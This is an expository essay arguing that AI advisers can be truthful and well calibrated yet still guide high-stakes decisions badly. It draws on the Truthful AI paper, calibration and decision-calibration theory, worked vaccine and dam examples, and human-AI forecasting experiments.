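# The argument that truthful, well-calibrated AI can still guide high-stakes decisions badly

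## The argument, its origin and its terms

The argument that truthful, well-calibrated AI can still guide high-stakes decisions badly is about what developers should aim for when they build AI systems that advise people. According to this argument, an adviser can state only truths, each with the confidence it deserves, and the person who follows the advice can still make a decision that a better adviser would have prevented. Developers would therefore still have a problem even if their systems never led people to act on falsehoods or on guesses presented as facts, which is a familiar worry about such systems.

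Suppose a health ministry must buy vaccines for a rural province and asks an AI adviser which of two products to choose. The adviser compares them on efficacy, price and delivery date, and every figure is correct. It gives an 80 per cent chance that the first product will arrive before the rains close the roads, and its 80 per cent forecasts come true eight times in ten. It correctly concludes that the first product is the better of the two. But both products spoil above −70 °C, and the province's clinics have only ordinary refrigerators. A slightly less effective third product would have kept in those refrigerators. The ministry buys the first, and most of the doses go to waste.

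A fact-checker would find no error in that answer, but its guidance was poor. Guidance here means everything an adviser does that shapes a decision, including what it asks, mentions, omits and stresses. The ministry asked about two products when it needed to know what its clinics could store, and the adviser answered the question as asked. It also left out the one fact that would have reversed the choice. Accurate advice can also guide badly if the adviser describes the options in wording that sways the choice, or dwells on minor matters, such as a small difference in price, and gives important ones a single line.

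### What counts as truthful

Whether the ministry's adviser was truthful depends on what "truthful" means. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) drew the distinctions that matter most here. The paper proposes standards for what AI systems may assert and institutions to uphold them. It dates from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and its main concern is systems that choose statements for their effect. For example, a sales system might learn which sentences lead to a purchase. If nothing in its training favours true sentences, it could produce personalised falsehoods for millions of customers.

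In the paper's usage, a system is *broadly* truthful if it meets nearly all the criteria one might hope for. It avoids both lying and misleading people with true statements. It is clear, informative, mostly cooperative in conversation, well calibrated, and open about the limits of its knowledge. *Narrow* truthfulness requires only that a system avoid false statements. It does not depend on why the system made a statement or how listeners react, and it almost never requires the system to disclose anything, since the system may always stay silent. The vaccine adviser easily passes the narrow test but looks doubtful on the broad one, because an informative and cooperative adviser would surely have mentioned the refrigerators.

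Evans and colleagues say they want AI to be broadly truthful, but for practical reasons they built their proposal on the narrow standard. Broad truthfulness is so vague that developers would be unsure what is expected of them, breaches would be hard to recognise, and institutions would have no transparent and fair basis for enforcement. They think that reducing falsehoods would still be a step towards the broader goal. They also rejected a standard against *damaging* falsehoods, because an evaluator would have to trace a statement's consequences well beyond the conversation, at great expense, and would miss people who never realised they had been deceived. Their standard therefore applies to statements rather than to their effects. This makes compliance much easier to check, but compliance doesn't show whether a system's effect on a decision was good.

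Even the narrow standard needed some adjustment, since neither a regulator nor the AI system always knows what is false. The proposed version prohibits *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. A statement that is more likely true than not may still breach the standard if the system made it with much more confidence than was warranted.

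Honesty is a different property. An honest system asserts only what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. The paper sets out the relations in logical form, with S standing for any statement:

- Truthful: for all S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for all S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for all S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

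A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Evans and colleagues preferred to set standards for truthfulness directly, partly because it is unclear how to establish what an AI system believes. A standard of honesty also leaves a loophole. If training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

All of these conditions restrict what a system states or believes, and none requires it to state anything. The authors point out that a system with no beliefs and no output meets every one. They therefore also want systems to become more likely to state any given truth when asked about it. They compare the two aims to soundness and completeness in logic, where a sound method proves only truths and a complete one proves all of them. But this kind of completeness depends on somebody asking, and nobody at the ministry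 asked about refrigerators.

Calibration belongs to a whole series of probability judgements. A forecaster is calibrated if, of the claims to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out true, for every *p* that it uses:

P(claim is true | stated probability = *p*) = *p*

Evans and colleagues list calibration among the criteria of broad truthfulness. An adviser that is narrowly truthful and also calibrated, like the one in the vaccine case, therefore falls between their narrow and broad standards. It does more than avoid falsehoods, but it is not required to be informative.

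### From truthfulness to wisdom

Interest in what makes advice good besides truthfulness grew gradually, partly among the same people. In April 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the second author of *Truthful AI*, launched an essay contest with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely consequences of advanced AI. *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000 in prizes for work on how AI might take over the kind of thinking that helps people act wisely. It defines wisdom as something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors", and describes the opposite as a plan in which each clever step follows well from the one before, but the resulting actions conflict with the original goal. The vaccine purchase fits this description. Comparing efficacy and picking the better product were both sensible steps, but the aim of getting people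 vaccinated was forgotten in the process.

Cotton-Barratt worried that an AI system's capacity for wisdom might lag behind its general ability, at a time when advanced AI will put people in situations so new that experience is little help. The announcement doesn't argue against truthfulness. One question in it is what proofs, audits or track records would let decision-makers correctly trust wise advice from AI, which is close to the concern of the 2021 paper. But truthfulness applies to statements, while wisdom applies to thinking and planning, so a system can plan foolishly and still report its plan truthfully.

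The judges also did not rule on whether truthfulness is enough. Cotton-Barratt coordinated the process, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, Bradford Saad, David Manley and Linh Chi Nguyen judged the entries after a fifth judge, Wei Dai, withdrew because of timing. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, they received 90 entries, and the winning essays dealt with what wisdom is and how one might train it. The top-placed entry, by Rudolf Laine, traced much of wisdom to mental habits shaped by past experience rather than to solutions worked out on the spot. Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, had doubts about wisdom as a goal. He asked whether anyone should want systems whose apparently deep insights people trust without a transparent line of reasoning behind them, and he recommended reading Laine alongside an essay titled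 "Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'". His objection bears on the wider argument because the narrow standard was attractive for being checkable, and nobody could check the reasons of such an adviser.

Chris Leong, who won another of the top prizes for essays on training wise AI, went on to lead a project on wise AI advisers at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in 2025. One member of the team came close to stating the argument, saying that designers can correct a chatbot that makes things up, but that its guidance may be correct as far as it goes and still leave out the user's character and circumstances, and that users may follow it blindly. The team member did not suggest that truthfulness is the wrong goal. The area was small at the time. Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, grouped the competition, Leong's writing and related work on AI and knowledge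 into one cluster, and noted that even people who work on AI safety rarely give "AI wisdom" sustained attention.

Much of the later work has come from Forethought, a research organisation that publishes work by both Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden, another author of the 2021 paper. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) presents tools for tracking the reliability of claims alongside tools for helping people make decisions they endorse. *Design Sketches* (2026) describes several of the decision tools, including a "deep briefing" system that would bring up non-obvious considerations and present the main trade-offs in more than one framing. It adds that people sometimes regret decisions because of how they approached them, not only because they lacked information. Forethought's exploratory note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) found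 that leading chatbots tended to analyse the question they were given and rarely challenged it.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden widened their interests without giving up on truthfulness. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, they still want AI systems that give more "truth-conducive" answers. They still treat calibration as a goal, but question how to define and measure it in domains without clear ground truth, such as the clarification of concepts. Neither man has retracted the earlier proposal, so anyone who wants the argument against relying on truthfulness alone has to assemble it themselves.

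### The argument in four steps

Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. Truthfulness and calibration constrain the statements that a system makes.
2. Guidance also depends on which statements the system makes, out of all those it could have made.
3. A system can therefore meet both standards and still guide badly.
4. The failures that result are large enough to need a target of their own.

Under narrow truthfulness, the conclusion in step 3 follows almost immediately. Let *T* be the set of all true statements the adviser could make to the ministry. Narrow truthfulness requires only that the adviser's answer *A* be a subset of *T*. The adviser can therefore leave out the sentence about refrigerators and still be truthful, even though the ministry's choice of vaccine depends on that sentence. The omission doesn't harm calibration either, because if everything the adviser states as certain is true,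 removing one such sentence leaves the share of true ones at 100 per cent.

Evans and colleagues largely grant this. They say a truthful system could still cherry-pick evidence, and they expect AI to get better at misleading people without violating any fixed norm of truthfulness. They propose making the norms more demanding over time and having users question the system about its earlier answers, a procedure they call truthfulness amplification.

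The inference is much less secure if truthfulness is understood broadly. An adviser that knew about the refrigerators and kept quiet has arguably misled the ministry with true statements, and it has certainly failed to be informative. It was therefore not truthful by the broad standard, and the case is no counterexample. A defender of truthfulness can treat each new piece of bad guidance as a similar lapse in informativeness or cooperation. But the more often they do this, the closer "broadly truthful" comes to meaning "gives good advice", and the standard becomes as hard to enforce as Evans and colleagues feared. A definition precise enough to check might instead require a relevant and complete answer to the question as the user put it. The adviser would meet that standard, because the ministry asked which of two products was better and got a complete answer, so the case would be a counterexample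 again. Much of the disagreement is about where the standard should lie between these extremes.

Step 4 is even more contentious because it is a claim about how large the problem is. If truthful systems sometimes guide decisions badly, developers might still do best to work on truthfulness and accept the failures that remain. A separate target makes sense only if the bad guidance does serious harm and most of it would persist despite work to make AI more truthful.

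Cotton-Barratt justified the competition by arguing that unwise actions could do great harm when the stakes are high, and that people will have little precedent for the decisions AI brings. Gooen, who builds tools for decision analysis, is enthusiastic about AI strategic advice but sceptical about how much good advice can change. Gooen thinks that conventional wisdom is often decent, and that major decisions go wrong more often because of conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness than because of a shortage of intelligence. Often, Gooen argues, somebody has already recommended the right course, to no effect. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to making advisers more truthful, so it does little to settle whether to work on their truthfulness or their judgement. Gooen also observes that forecasting organisations, whose business is accurate probabilities, have struggled to produce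 estimates that are relevant to anyone's decisions, which supports the argument more directly.

It is harder to judge how much of the problem would remain if AI were truthful. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden estimated that the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of one. If that is right, accurate beliefs would provide much of the protection that others attribute to wisdom. However, the estimate assumes that decision-makers themselves are calibrated about takeover risk, the question that matters most. An adviser could be calibrated on every topic a government raised and still leave its view of takeover risk unchanged, because the subject might never come up.

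### Failing to disclose and failing to see

Separating failures by whether the AI adviser had the relevant point helps show which ones better truthfulness would remove. In a *failure to disclose*, the system has the point but does not state it, while in a *failure to see*, it does not have the point at all. Finnveden's article similarly distinguishes what AI systems can work out from what they communicate to people, and treats these as separate kinds of work. Improving a system's ability to understand and predict the world is largely a technical problem, but getting people to receive and rightly trust its findings also depends on norms, laws and independent evaluation.

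Whether broad truthfulness would have helped in the vaccine case depends on what the adviser had considered. It may have had the province's equipment records, connected them with the storage requirements, and left the matter out because the question was about something else. A broadly truthful system would have mentioned it, and a narrowly truthful one would have had to admit it under questioning or refuse to answer. If the adviser never considered storage, however, the demands of broad truthfulness barely apply. Openness about the limits of one's knowledge comes closest, but an adviser can warn about a particular gap only if it has some inkling of it, and a general warning that it may have missed something would not have led the ministry to check its refrigerators.

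The ministry would have read the same answer in both cases, so the text cannot show which failure occurred. In one test from Finnveden's article, published by Forethought, evaluators would check whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after talking with an AI system about related matters. If people did systematically worse, that would suggest the system misleads them, even if every sentence was true. The result would still not identify the cause, since a system that withholds a point could do as badly as one that lacks it.

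Some cases are borderline. An adviser might have the doses' storage temperature in one document and the clinics' equipment in another, and never put them together. The relevant point is that these doses will spoil in these clinics, and until the system infers this, the failure is one of seeing. It is also easy to fix, because a single question about storage would probably prompt the inference. Questioning the adviser won't bring out the missing point if it requires evidence that nobody has gathered, or a way of thinking about the problem that the system lacks.

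## What truthfulness and calibration guarantee to a person who must decide

A person who takes advice from a truthful system can rely on each individual statement it makes. This is very useful on settled matters, such as the temperature at which a vaccine spoils. But many hard decisions also depend on things that nobody knows yet, where truthfulness alone is less helpful. If an adviser gives a 10 per cent chance of a flood and the flood comes, the adviser's statement was not necessarily false. Calibration partly addresses this problem, because people can check a series of such forecasts against what happened. Researchers in meteorology, statistics and computer science have worked out, often with proofs, what calibrated forecasts can guarantee to people who act on them.

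### Calibration and informativeness

Real forecasters are rarely calibrated exactly, and Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, measure the shortfall as

Cal = Σₚ |p·nₚ − mₚ|

where nₚ is the number of times the forecaster said *p*, and mₚ is the number of those times that the event happened. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on 100 days, 40 of which turn out wet, adds |30 − 40| = 10 to the total.

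It takes almost no skill to bring this error to zero. A forecaster only has to know how often the event happens overall and repeat that figure every time. The Brier score separates such a forecaster from a useful one. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower scores are better. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three parts:

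Brier score = miscalibration − informativeness + base-rate uncertainty

= (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here the forecaster gave the event probability pₖ on nₖ of the N occasions, the event happened on a share oₖ of those nₖ occasions, and ō is the share of all N occasions on which it happened. Murphy called the first term reliability and the second resolution. Reliability is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution is larger when the shares oₖ are further from ō. The last term depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

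*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended this split from the Brier score to proper scores in general, meaning those on which forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they really hold. It also showed that a better-informed forecaster gains on the resolution term. A forecaster can therefore be perfectly calibrated but completely uninformative.

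### The dams

The difference can lead to large losses. Suppose a water authority manages 1,000 old dams, and one in ten will fail in the coming rains. Evacuating the valley below a dam causes a loss of 20, whether or not the dam fails. A failure above an unevacuated valley causes a loss of 100. If a dam fails with probability *p*, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so the authority should evacuate whenever *p* is above 20 per cent.

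Forecaster A knows only the overall failure rate and gives every dam a 10 per cent chance of failing. Forecaster B has studied the inspection reports and gives nine dams in ten a 1 per cent chance and the rest a 91 per cent chance. Both are perfectly calibrated. With A's forecasts, the authority never evacuates, 100 dams fail above occupied valleys, and the average loss is 10 per dam. With B's, it evacuates below 100 dams at a cost of 2,000. Nine of the other 900 dams fail, adding a loss of 900, so the average is 2.9 per dam. With perfect foresight, the authority would evacuate below only the dams that fail, and the average would be 2.

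B would be at least as good as A for any other authority too, whatever its costs. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of how people learn from an AI system's confidence, states the theorem behind this, which dates from the statistician David Blackwell's work in 1951. If one calibrated set of forecasts is a *mean-preserving spread* of another, every decision-maker does at least as well with the first. B's forecasts are such a spread of A's because B replaces A's forecast of 10 per cent with a mixture of 1 and 91 per cent that averages 10.

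For many pairs of calibrated forecasters, neither is better for every decision. Suppose Forecaster C gives half the dams no chance of failing and the other half a 20 per cent chance, while Forecaster D gives one dam in 26 a 60 per cent chance and the rest 8 per cent. If both are calibrated, their Brier scores are identical, at 0.08. Suppose also that a failure without evacuation costs an authority 100. If evacuation costs 20, the authority loses an average of 10 per dam with C and about 8.5 with D. If evacuation costs 5, it loses 2.5 with C and 5 with D. Which forecaster gives better guidance depends on the decision, so it cannot be determined from calibration and Brier scores alone.

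More truthfulness would turn A into B if A had the inspection reports and left them out, because broad truthfulness forbids that omission. If A never had the reports, or could not interpret them, only better evidence or better reasoning will help.

If the authority can also open the spillway gates before the rains, it can lower the water behind every dam and remove the risk entirely, at a loss of 1 per dam. The authority asked only how likely each dam was to fail, so that it could choose between evacuating and waiting. No answer to that question, however accurate, gets the loss below 2, but an adviser who mentions the gates lets the authority reduce it to 1.

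| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Informativeness | Brier score | Loss per dam, evacuating or waiting | Loss per dam if the authority can also lower the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 10 | 1 |
| Forecaster B | 0 | 0.0729 | 0.0171 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |

The new option also changes what the forecasts are worth. With A's forecasts, the authority lowers the water at every dam and pays 1 per dam. With B's, it lowers the water at the dangerous dams, and at the safe ones it can either pay 1 to lower the water or accept an expected loss of 1. Its expected loss is again 1 per dam, so B's forecasts are no longer worth more than A's. Perfect foresight would still reduce the loss, because the authority would lower the water only at dams that were going to fail.

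These costs favour the overlooked option. If it cost 15 per dam to lower the water, knowing about that option would save only 0.5 per dam with B's forecasts and nothing with A's. A missing option can matter more than any possible improvement in forecasting, but an invented example cannot show how often this happens.

### What calibration guarantees to people who act on forecasts

Forecasters rarely know how people will use their forecasts. The same forecast may help one person decide whether to take an umbrella and another decide whether to close an airport. Kleinberg and colleagues asked what a forecaster can guarantee to someone whose aims it does not know, and found that a good Brier score is not enough.

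One example is a bet on an event that happens in half of all rounds. In each round, a forecaster says with certainty that the event will or won't happen, and is right 80 per cent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50 per cent. A bettor must back one side in each round. Backing the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, while backing its absence wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. A bettor who is told "50 per cent" every time always backs the event and earns 0.4 a round on average. A bettor who trusts the bold forecaster earns only 0.3, despite the forecaster's better score. The forecaster's overconfidence causes the loss. If it had said 80 and 20 per cent instead of 100 and 0, it would have been calibrated, and the bettor would have backed the event every time, because that bet gains on average whenever the chance is above 10 per cent.

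Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration prevents this kind of harm in general. They define a person's regret as the total they lose by following the forecasts instead of acting on the overall rate of the event in every round. For anyone whose gains and losses in each round lie between −1 and 1,

regret ≤ 4 × Cal

If the calibration error grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero for every such person at once, even if the forecaster knows nothing about any of them. Few standards for advice come with a guarantee this broad, which is a good reason to want calibrated AI advisers.

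Calibration is sufficient for this result but not necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues define *U-calibration error* as the largest regret that any such person could suffer. Keeping this error low is necessary and sufficient to protect everybody, and it is easier than achieving full calibration. Their method keeps U-calibration error to the order of T^0.5 over T rounds, whereas earlier work proved that ordinary calibration error must, in the worst case, grow at least as fast as T^0.528.

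However, the guarantee only compares the forecasts with the overall rate of the event. Forecaster A states just that rate, so A's listeners have no regret in this sense, even though they lose 10 per dam. Calibration ensures only that people can do at least as well as they would by knowing the base rate and nothing else. The guarantee also takes the person's list of actions as given. If a bettor has two bets, or an authority sees two courses of action, the guarantee covers only the choice between those two.

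Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider a company that sells hospitals a system for estimating the probability of various skin diseases from a photograph. The hospitals offer different treatments and weigh errors differently, so each will worry that the company built the system around another hospital's priorities. Full calibration would reassure them all, but it is very hard to achieve when there are many possible diseases. Each forecast is a list of probabilities, one for each disease, and the number of different lists can grow exponentially with the number of diseases, as can the data needed to check them.

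Their solution, *decision calibration*, requires accuracy only where it could affect a choice. Let ℓ be the loss from taking an action when a given outcome occurs, and let δ be a rule that picks an action from the forecast p̂(X), where X is the information about the case. Then, for every loss function and decision rule in a chosen set,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast probabilities, and Y is the real outcome. The left side is the loss the hospital expects if it believes the forecasts, and the right side is the loss it will actually suffer.

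This gives the hospital two assurances. It cannot do better by acting on the forecasts as if it had another loss function in the set, so it may as well take them at face value. It also knows in advance the average loss from its decisions. The water authority would get the second assurance even from Forecaster A, since it could correctly expect a loss of 10 per dam.

Zhao and colleagues showed that decision calibration needs only a manageable amount of data when people choose among a limited number of actions. They tested their method on public skin images covering seven categories of disease. Before correction, a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment would generally have lost much more than the forecasts implied. Afterwards, the expected and actual losses almost matched. The decisions improved only slightly, which suggests the main gain was in knowing how much loss to expect.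 However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that no algorithm can achieve full decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of categories, given a common assumption about which problems are hard for computers.

A forecaster who always states the base rate passes Zhao and colleagues' test, so they also require that their correction not make the forecasts less accurate. They guarantee results only on average over a population, which is useful to a hospital but not to a particular patient. The guarantees also cover only people who decide from the forecast alone, which excludes a doctor who has examined the patient or an official who has walked along the dam.

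### When the person has information of their own

People usually stay in charge of a decision because they know things that the AI does not. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibrated confidence can be the wrong signal for such people. They assume that a rational person is at least as willing to act when both their own confidence and the AI's are higher. For example, someone who would treat a patient when both are 70 per cent confident that it will help would also do so when both are 80 per cent confident. In infinitely many possible situations, no one who decides this way can make the best use of a perfectly calibrated AI, even if their own confidence is also a good guide.

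A second set of dams shows how this can happen. The AI system has old plans showing which of 80 dams have buried drains, but it has no data on whether the ground below them is wet or dry. A district officer can see the ground below each dam but has never heard of the drains. At a dam without drains, wet ground means a leak. At a dam with drains, wet ground means the drains are working, and dry ground may mean they are blocked.

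| | No drains: AI says 10% | Drains: AI says 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dry ground, officer calm | 40 dams, none fail | 20 dams, 8 fail (40%) |
| Wet ground, officer worried | 10 dams, 5 fail (50%) | 10 dams, 1 fails (10%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 5 of the 50 dams it rates at 10 per cent fail, as do 9 of the 30 it rates at 30 per cent. The officer's worry about wet ground is informative too, because 30 per cent of the wet dams fail and only 13 per cent of the dry ones. But wet dams rated at 30 per cent, which ought to be the most alarming, are fairly safe. With the costs used earlier, the best policy is to evacuate below the wet dams rated at 10 per cent and the dry dams rated at 30 per cent, for a total loss of 700. An officer who becomes more cautious as either warning grows stronger would never choose that policy. Their best option is to evacuate everywhere except below the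 40 safest dams, for a total loss of 800.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately at each level of the person's own confidence. The officer with wet ground would then hear 50 per cent or 10 per cent, and the officer with dry ground 0 or 40 per cent. In each case, the best rule is simply to evacuate above 20 per cent. To do this, the AI has to ask how worried the officer is before it gives its figure. An adviser that can use ordinary language could instead explain that the dam has drains and what wet ground means there. Both remedies go beyond calibration as people usually measure it, though the second is close to the informativeness that broad truthfulness already requires.

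The 2023 paper looked at how often this happens outside examples, using existing data from 471 Americans. They judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes, before and after seeing an AI's confidence. In all four tasks, people judged better with the AI than alone. But they did better than the AI alone only in the city task, where the AI's confidence fitted best with their own. This is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges, because the tasks differed in other ways. The AI's confidence was also imperfectly calibrated in these tasks, so the data cannot separate the effects of poor fit from those of ordinary miscalibration.

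*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile. They gave their confidence, saw the AI's, and could then change their guess. In three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated by design, and the groups differed in which cards the players saw. In one of these groups, when a pile held more red cards than the AI's confidence implied, the game tended to show players too few red cards, so their impression worked against the AI's information.

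The AI was calibrated, but it helped some players more than others. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. The groups had seen different evidence, however, so the size of that gap is hard to interpret. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison, because its members saw the same kind of misleading cards as the poorly aligned group but had an AI whose confidence the researchers had adjusted to fit the players' own. The improvement over the poorly aligned group was only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for it was strong only among players who had started with the right guess. The theoretical problem is real, but this experiment does not show that fixing it brings large gains.

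People can learn from experience when to trust an AI, but they may make worse decisions while they are learning. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) puts bounds on the resulting loss. Let H be the number of confidence levels that the person uses, B the number that the AI uses, and T the number of decisions. In the worst case, the total loss from not yet knowing the best policy grows at least in proportion to √(H·B·T), since the person may have to learn separately what each combination of the two confidences means. With perfect alignment, it grows no faster than √(H·T·log T), because the person needs to learn only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, and the number of levels the AI uses no longer matters. Both results assume that the person finds out what happened after every decision. An official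 who decides only once whether to evacuate a valley can't learn this way.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the study of AI confidence and learning mentioned earlier, reports another case in which the best-calibrated figures were not the most useful. In it, 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer, before and after practising with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw probabilities recalibrated to match its accuracy, most of them close to 0 or 100 per cent. A third saw only its verdicts. When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the over-cautious probabilities were better calibrated than before. Their calibration error, measured by the first term of Murphy's split, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while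 the other groups' error stayed about the same.

The novices had been far too confident, and a well-calibrated AI did nothing to correct that. However, the over-cautious group did not become more accurate than the others; all three improved by about 3 percentage points. The result also does not show that a system must misstate its confidence to teach. The researchers had trained the original model on the judgements of skilled human annotators, so its figures expressed a human level of certainty. A truthful system could presumably show the same figures and describe them as roughly how sure a trained person would be. The experiment did not test whether novices would learn as much from figures labelled that way.

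### An early experiment with forecasting assistants

In these experiments the AI showed people only a prediction. An adviser that people can talk to may help or harm them in other ways, and *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this. In November 2023, people recruited online forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of migrants arriving in Europe across the Mediterranean, and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. The analysis covered 991 participants, all of whom could consult an AI assistant.

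Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the leading models. The researchers told one group's model to follow the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and to balance overconfidence against underconfidence. They told the other group's model to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast. When the researchers asked both versions of GPT-4-Turbo for forecasts directly, the biased one was further from the truth on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471 per cent, against 20 per cent for the other.

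People who used the biased assistant nevertheless did about as well as those who used the superforecasting assistant. Average error was 28 per cent lower than the control group's with the biased assistant and 24 per cent lower with the superforecasting one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the reductions were 29 per cent with the biased assistant and 41 per cent with the superforecasting one, and that difference was significant. The researchers made this second comparison only after they had seen the data, so it deserves less weight.

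On either reading, the result is puzzling if the quality of advice follows from the accuracy of the adviser's forecasts. One assistant was wrong by a factor of nearly six on one question, yet its users made much more accurate estimates than the control group. They may have discounted its wilder figures, or the conversation may have given them facts and a way to approach the question, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show how either assistant compares with no AI, because the control group had a chatbot too. And it measured only errors in numerical estimates, which no participant had to use to make a decision. The model that Schoenegger and colleagues tested is now three years old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. Their finding that a conversation can be useful even when its forecasts are poor shows that guidance consists of more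 than forecasts, a point that can be used both for and against the argument about truthful AI.

### Where there is no stable probability

Everything so far has assumed a long series of similar cases with a known set of outcomes, but many of the decisions that people most want help with do not come in such a series. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychologists and computer scientists, calls them intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. It treats wisdom as the abilities people use to handle such problems. This sense of wisdom is wider than that of the AI Impacts competition, which was about avoiding large-scale errors.

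They list seven ways in which a problem can be intractable. Two concern goals. The values at stake may have no common scale, or the outcome may change what the person wants. Better probabilities would not settle the matter in either case. The other five bear on calibration, but in quite different ways.

- *Radically uncertain* problems have outcomes that nobody can list in full. A forecaster can be calibrated about every possibility on the list and have no forecast at all for the one that occurs.
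- *Nonstationary* problems arise from a process that changes over time. If rainfall patterns shift, dams that used to fail once in ten years may fail once in five, and a record of calibration from the old climate no longer supports the new forecasts.
- *Out-of-distribution* problems lie far beyond anything in the forecaster's experience, so there is no relevant record to begin with.
- *Chaotic* problems depend so strongly on their starting conditions that tiny differences lead to very different results.
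- *Computationally explosive* problems have a best answer that a system could find only with impossibly large resources.

Chaos is arguably less of a threat to calibration than the others. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town six months from now, but a forecaster can still give the usual frequency of rain for that date and be calibrated. Chaos does make the forecast uninformative, which leaves every forecaster in the position of Forecaster A. Problems that are too large to compute may have a similar effect, if the forecaster can still use a rough overall rate.

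A defender of calibration also has a good reply to the objection that processes change. The theorem from Kleinberg and colleagues does not assume that a stable probability exists, because calibration in this sense describes the forecaster's record. In their model, an adversary may fix any sequence of outcomes in advance, and a forecaster who keeps adjusting to past results can still become calibrated over time. But the method needs many rounds, prompt news of each result, and an event that stays the same from one round to the next. It protects people on average over the whole sequence, so it offers very little to a government that faces a new kind of decision once, with results that will take decades to appear.

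Johnson and colleagues still count calibration among the things a wise system needs. They argue that wisdom depends heavily on *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking, which includes intellectual humility, or awareness of what one does and does not know. They expect systems with well-calibrated confidence to be safer because such systems can focus on the most likely risks. On this view, it would be a mistake to treat calibration and wisdom as rival goals.

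Their reservation is that most existing tests of metacognition in AI measure whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers have good methods for this, but the tests usually cover a single domain under controlled laboratory conditions. They do not measure skills such as noticing that a familiar method no longer fits the situation, or seeking out someone who sees the problem differently. A developer who relied on these tests could make a system very good at estimating which dams will fail without finding out whether it would suggest lowering the water behind them.

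## Answering the wrong question

An adviser answers the wrong question when its answer is correct but does not settle what the person should do. The water authority asked how likely each dam was to fail, but no answer to that question would have shown that it should lower the water. The adviser may do exactly what the person asked, and the person may never learn that anything went wrong.

Statisticians call giving the right answer to the wrong problem an *error of the third kind*. The first two kinds, in hypothesis testing, are rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one. The American statistician Allyn Kimball wrote about the third kind in 1957 as a mistake consultants make, and he blamed poor communication between them and their clients. Frederick Mosteller, another statistician, had used the phrase more narrowly in 1948, for correctly rejecting a hypothesis for the wrong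 reason. The idea later spread to operations research and management, and in 1974 Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham defined the error as the probability of solving the wrong problem when one should have solved the right one. More data can reduce the first two kinds of error, but not the third if the data is about the wrong problem. Similarly, better calibration in an AI adviser doesn't correct for answering the wrong question.

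A question can be the wrong one in at least three ways, and the ministry buying vaccines could have run into any of them:

- It may contain a false assumption. The ministry might ask how long the doses will keep in its clinics' freezers when the clinics have none.
- It may list too few options. The ministry asked which of two products was better, and a third would have suited it best.
- It may come too early. The ministry might ask for the best vaccine before anyone has checked what the clinics can store.

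Requesting missing details and correcting false claims in a question are different skills. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes *AskBench*, a test that scores models on each separately.

### False assumptions

Every question rests on assumptions, and a helpful answer can accidentally reinforce them. If the ministry asks how long the doses will last in its freezers, "six months" may be correct for any suitable freezer, but the answer will also make the ministry more confident that its clinics have suitable freezers.

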